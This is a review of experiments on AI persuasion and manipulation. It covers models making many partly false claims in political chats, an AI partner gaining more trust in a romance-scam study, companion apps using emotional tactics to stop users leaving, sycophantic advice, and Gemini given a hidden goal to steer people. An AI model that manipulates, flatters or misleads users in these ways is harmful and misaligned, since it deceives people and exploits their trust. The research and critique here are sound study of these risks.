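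Two of the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared depend on understanding the other person. Deep canvassing involves listening without judgement and talking about personal experiences, and moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Both persuaded people significantly less than the basic instruction did. These methods might work better in person or over a longer period than in a nine-minute text chat. The models could also have followed the instructions badly.

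Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experiment's conditions, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so some of this may be because the replies were also more confident or better organised.

Many of the claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A version of Llama explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one simply told to use information, so the false claims were probably a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. They still misled people, and a false statistic is not a good reason for someone to change their mind.

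Other research on personalisation is mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages influenced readers more when they matched the reader's psychological profile. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes some experiments that found small gains and others that found none. It argues that the more useful question is which kind of personalisation works best. These experiments did not test noticing how someone feels at that moment, which differs from fitting a message to their personality.

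Participants in the political study were paid, although they could stop after two exchanges and completed seven on average. Few people may want a long, fact-filled discussion of politics with a chatbot outside a survey.

### Trust after a week of messages

Brief debates give people little time to form a bond. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance scams through a longer, more personal exchange. For a week, 22 volunteers texted daily with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system. The conversations stayed platonic, and at the end each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

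Volunteers reported more emotional trust in the AI partner and a stronger connection with it than with the human partner. They also complied with its request more often (46% compared with 18%, which corresponds to ten and four of the 22 volunteers). An exact test gives a *p*-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests, so the difference in compliance could be due to chance. The AI partner also recommended a productivity app while the human partner recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have wanted one more than the other.

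The researchers suggest that the AI came across as an attentive, caring listener, and several volunteers described it that way. This is the most direct sign in any of these experiments that perceived empathy might give a model influence, but the study did not test that explanation. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, so the trust might have come from more frequent contact instead. The result also does not show what would happen if people knew they were talking to an AI, since labeling a partner as human can itself increase closeness.

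The human partners were not experienced fraudsters, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money. The researchers also interviewed 34 people with inside knowledge of real scam operations, who all said that workers used ChatGPT every day for tasks such as translating and polishing messages. Senior staff still handled the final request for money, which the insiders considered too important to automate.

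### Appeals from companion apps

Companion apps offer users an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, and their makers can earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six such apps respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 responses from each app, with GPT-4o playing the user. Across five of the apps, 37% of responses used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, with rates for individual apps ranging from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth, a wellness app, never used one.

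The researchers then tested whether such messages work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and chose a farewell message. They received one of six fixed replies and could then leave or continue.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |
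| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The paper's abstract describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, but this amounted to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. The most effective tactic also had a built-in advantage, because users had to reply to find out what the "one more thing" was.

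Of the five replies, the openly needy one was the least effective. Statistical analysis linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, not to guilt or enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. So people's habits of courtesy, learned with other people, also gave the chatbot some influence over them.

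A second experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This suggests that its effect didn't depend on an emotional bond, although ten extra minutes would add little closeness. In a third experiment, people who read the needy or restraining replies were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" reply did not have this effect, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral one.

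The experiments did not include human partners, and the researchers chose the replies in advance. The experiments show that a well-timed sentence can make people stay longer, but not that a model can judge what a particular person will find hard to resist.

### Advice that sides with the user

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all of them posts where voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models said the writer was not at fault.

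To measure the effect on users, the researchers asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version and half got one willing to disagree. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

| Effect of the sycophantic version, on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
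| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.34 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller for real conflicts, where people had their own memories and views to draw on. The study had no comparison group without advice, so part of the difference may come from the other version persuading people that they were at fault. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the chat and did not check whether anyone apologised later.

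Agreement seems to have mattered more than a humanlike manner. Cheng and colleagues report that the effects held whether the replies to the imagined conflicts were humanlike or machine-like. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A reply can therefore do harm by validating the user's feelings while leaving out someone else's. Warmth and agreement can still occur together, since the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were also more likely to accept users' false beliefs.

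Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. So people can rate advice highly even when it makes them less willing to mend a relationship. It is debatable whether this counts as manipulation, because nobody designed the advice to exploit the user. But preference training rewards replies that get high ratings.

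### An evaluation of harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly with Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a preference about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, then learned more and stated their preference again. Afterwards they could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, but participants didn't know this until the end.

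One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. With one group, Gemini was told to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. With the other, it had no such instructions and was told not to deceive.

Gemini's influence depended heavily on the subject:

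- **Finance:** both versions changed people's preferences more than the cards did, and more people put bonus money into the investment strategy.
- **Public policy:** both versions changed more opinions than the cards and led more people to sign a petition, but not to donate significantly more.
- **Health:** the version with manipulative instructions reversed more preferences than the cards, but neither version significantly changed what people did. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

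The reason for the weak health results is unclear. Gemini's safeguards may have made it less engaging on health. The cards in that experiment also imitated reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive.

In the policy chats, a model acting as judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of Gemini's messages when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. The instructions did not make Gemini significantly more effective at changing policy opinions, which is evidence against the idea that the techniques produced most of its influence.

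Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are correlations within conversations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may have used appeals to fear or guilt when a person was already resisting, which would make them look less effective than they were.

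Comparing Gemini with cards also limits what the evaluation shows about manipulation, because some of Gemini's lead probably comes from conversation being more persuasive than written text. In the political study, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model. The evaluation had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether Gemini is more manipulative than a salesperson or campaigner.

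Gemini 3 Pro is the newest model in any of these experiments, and stronger models have since replaced it. The results for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are older. In the political study, larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same later training, so current models may well do better than the models tested.

### Do emotional scores predict influence?

None of these experiments compared a model's emotional intelligence score, or ratings of its empathy, with its influence over people. The romance-scam study came closest by measuring both how connected volunteers felt and whether they complied, but it included only one AI system and 22 volunteers. The sycophancy experiments measured the quality of replies and trust in the chatbot, not perceived empathy. These experiments therefore provide no basis for predicting how manipulative a model would be from its score on a test such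 as the STEM.

Researchers could look for a link between emotional intelligence and persuasiveness by giving emotional intelligence tests to the models from the political study, whose persuasiveness is known. With 17 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Researchers would also have to adjust for the models' general capability. The two versions of GPT-4o would be useful to compare because they are thought to be similar in size but differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. If readers found the more persuasive version no more empathetic, empathy probably wouldn't explain that difference.

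A more informative controlled experiment would have the same model make the same request with the same facts in three versions: one warm, one neutral, and one that adapted to signs of each person's mood. Participants would have to know whether they were talking to an AI, and the experiment would have to measure what they did, preferably weeks later. Professional human persuaders should make the same request for comparison. If the warm version got more people to comply than the neutral one, perceived empathy would be a source of influence. If only the version that adapted to mood increased compliance, the cause would be closer to the skill that emotional intelligence tests try to measure.
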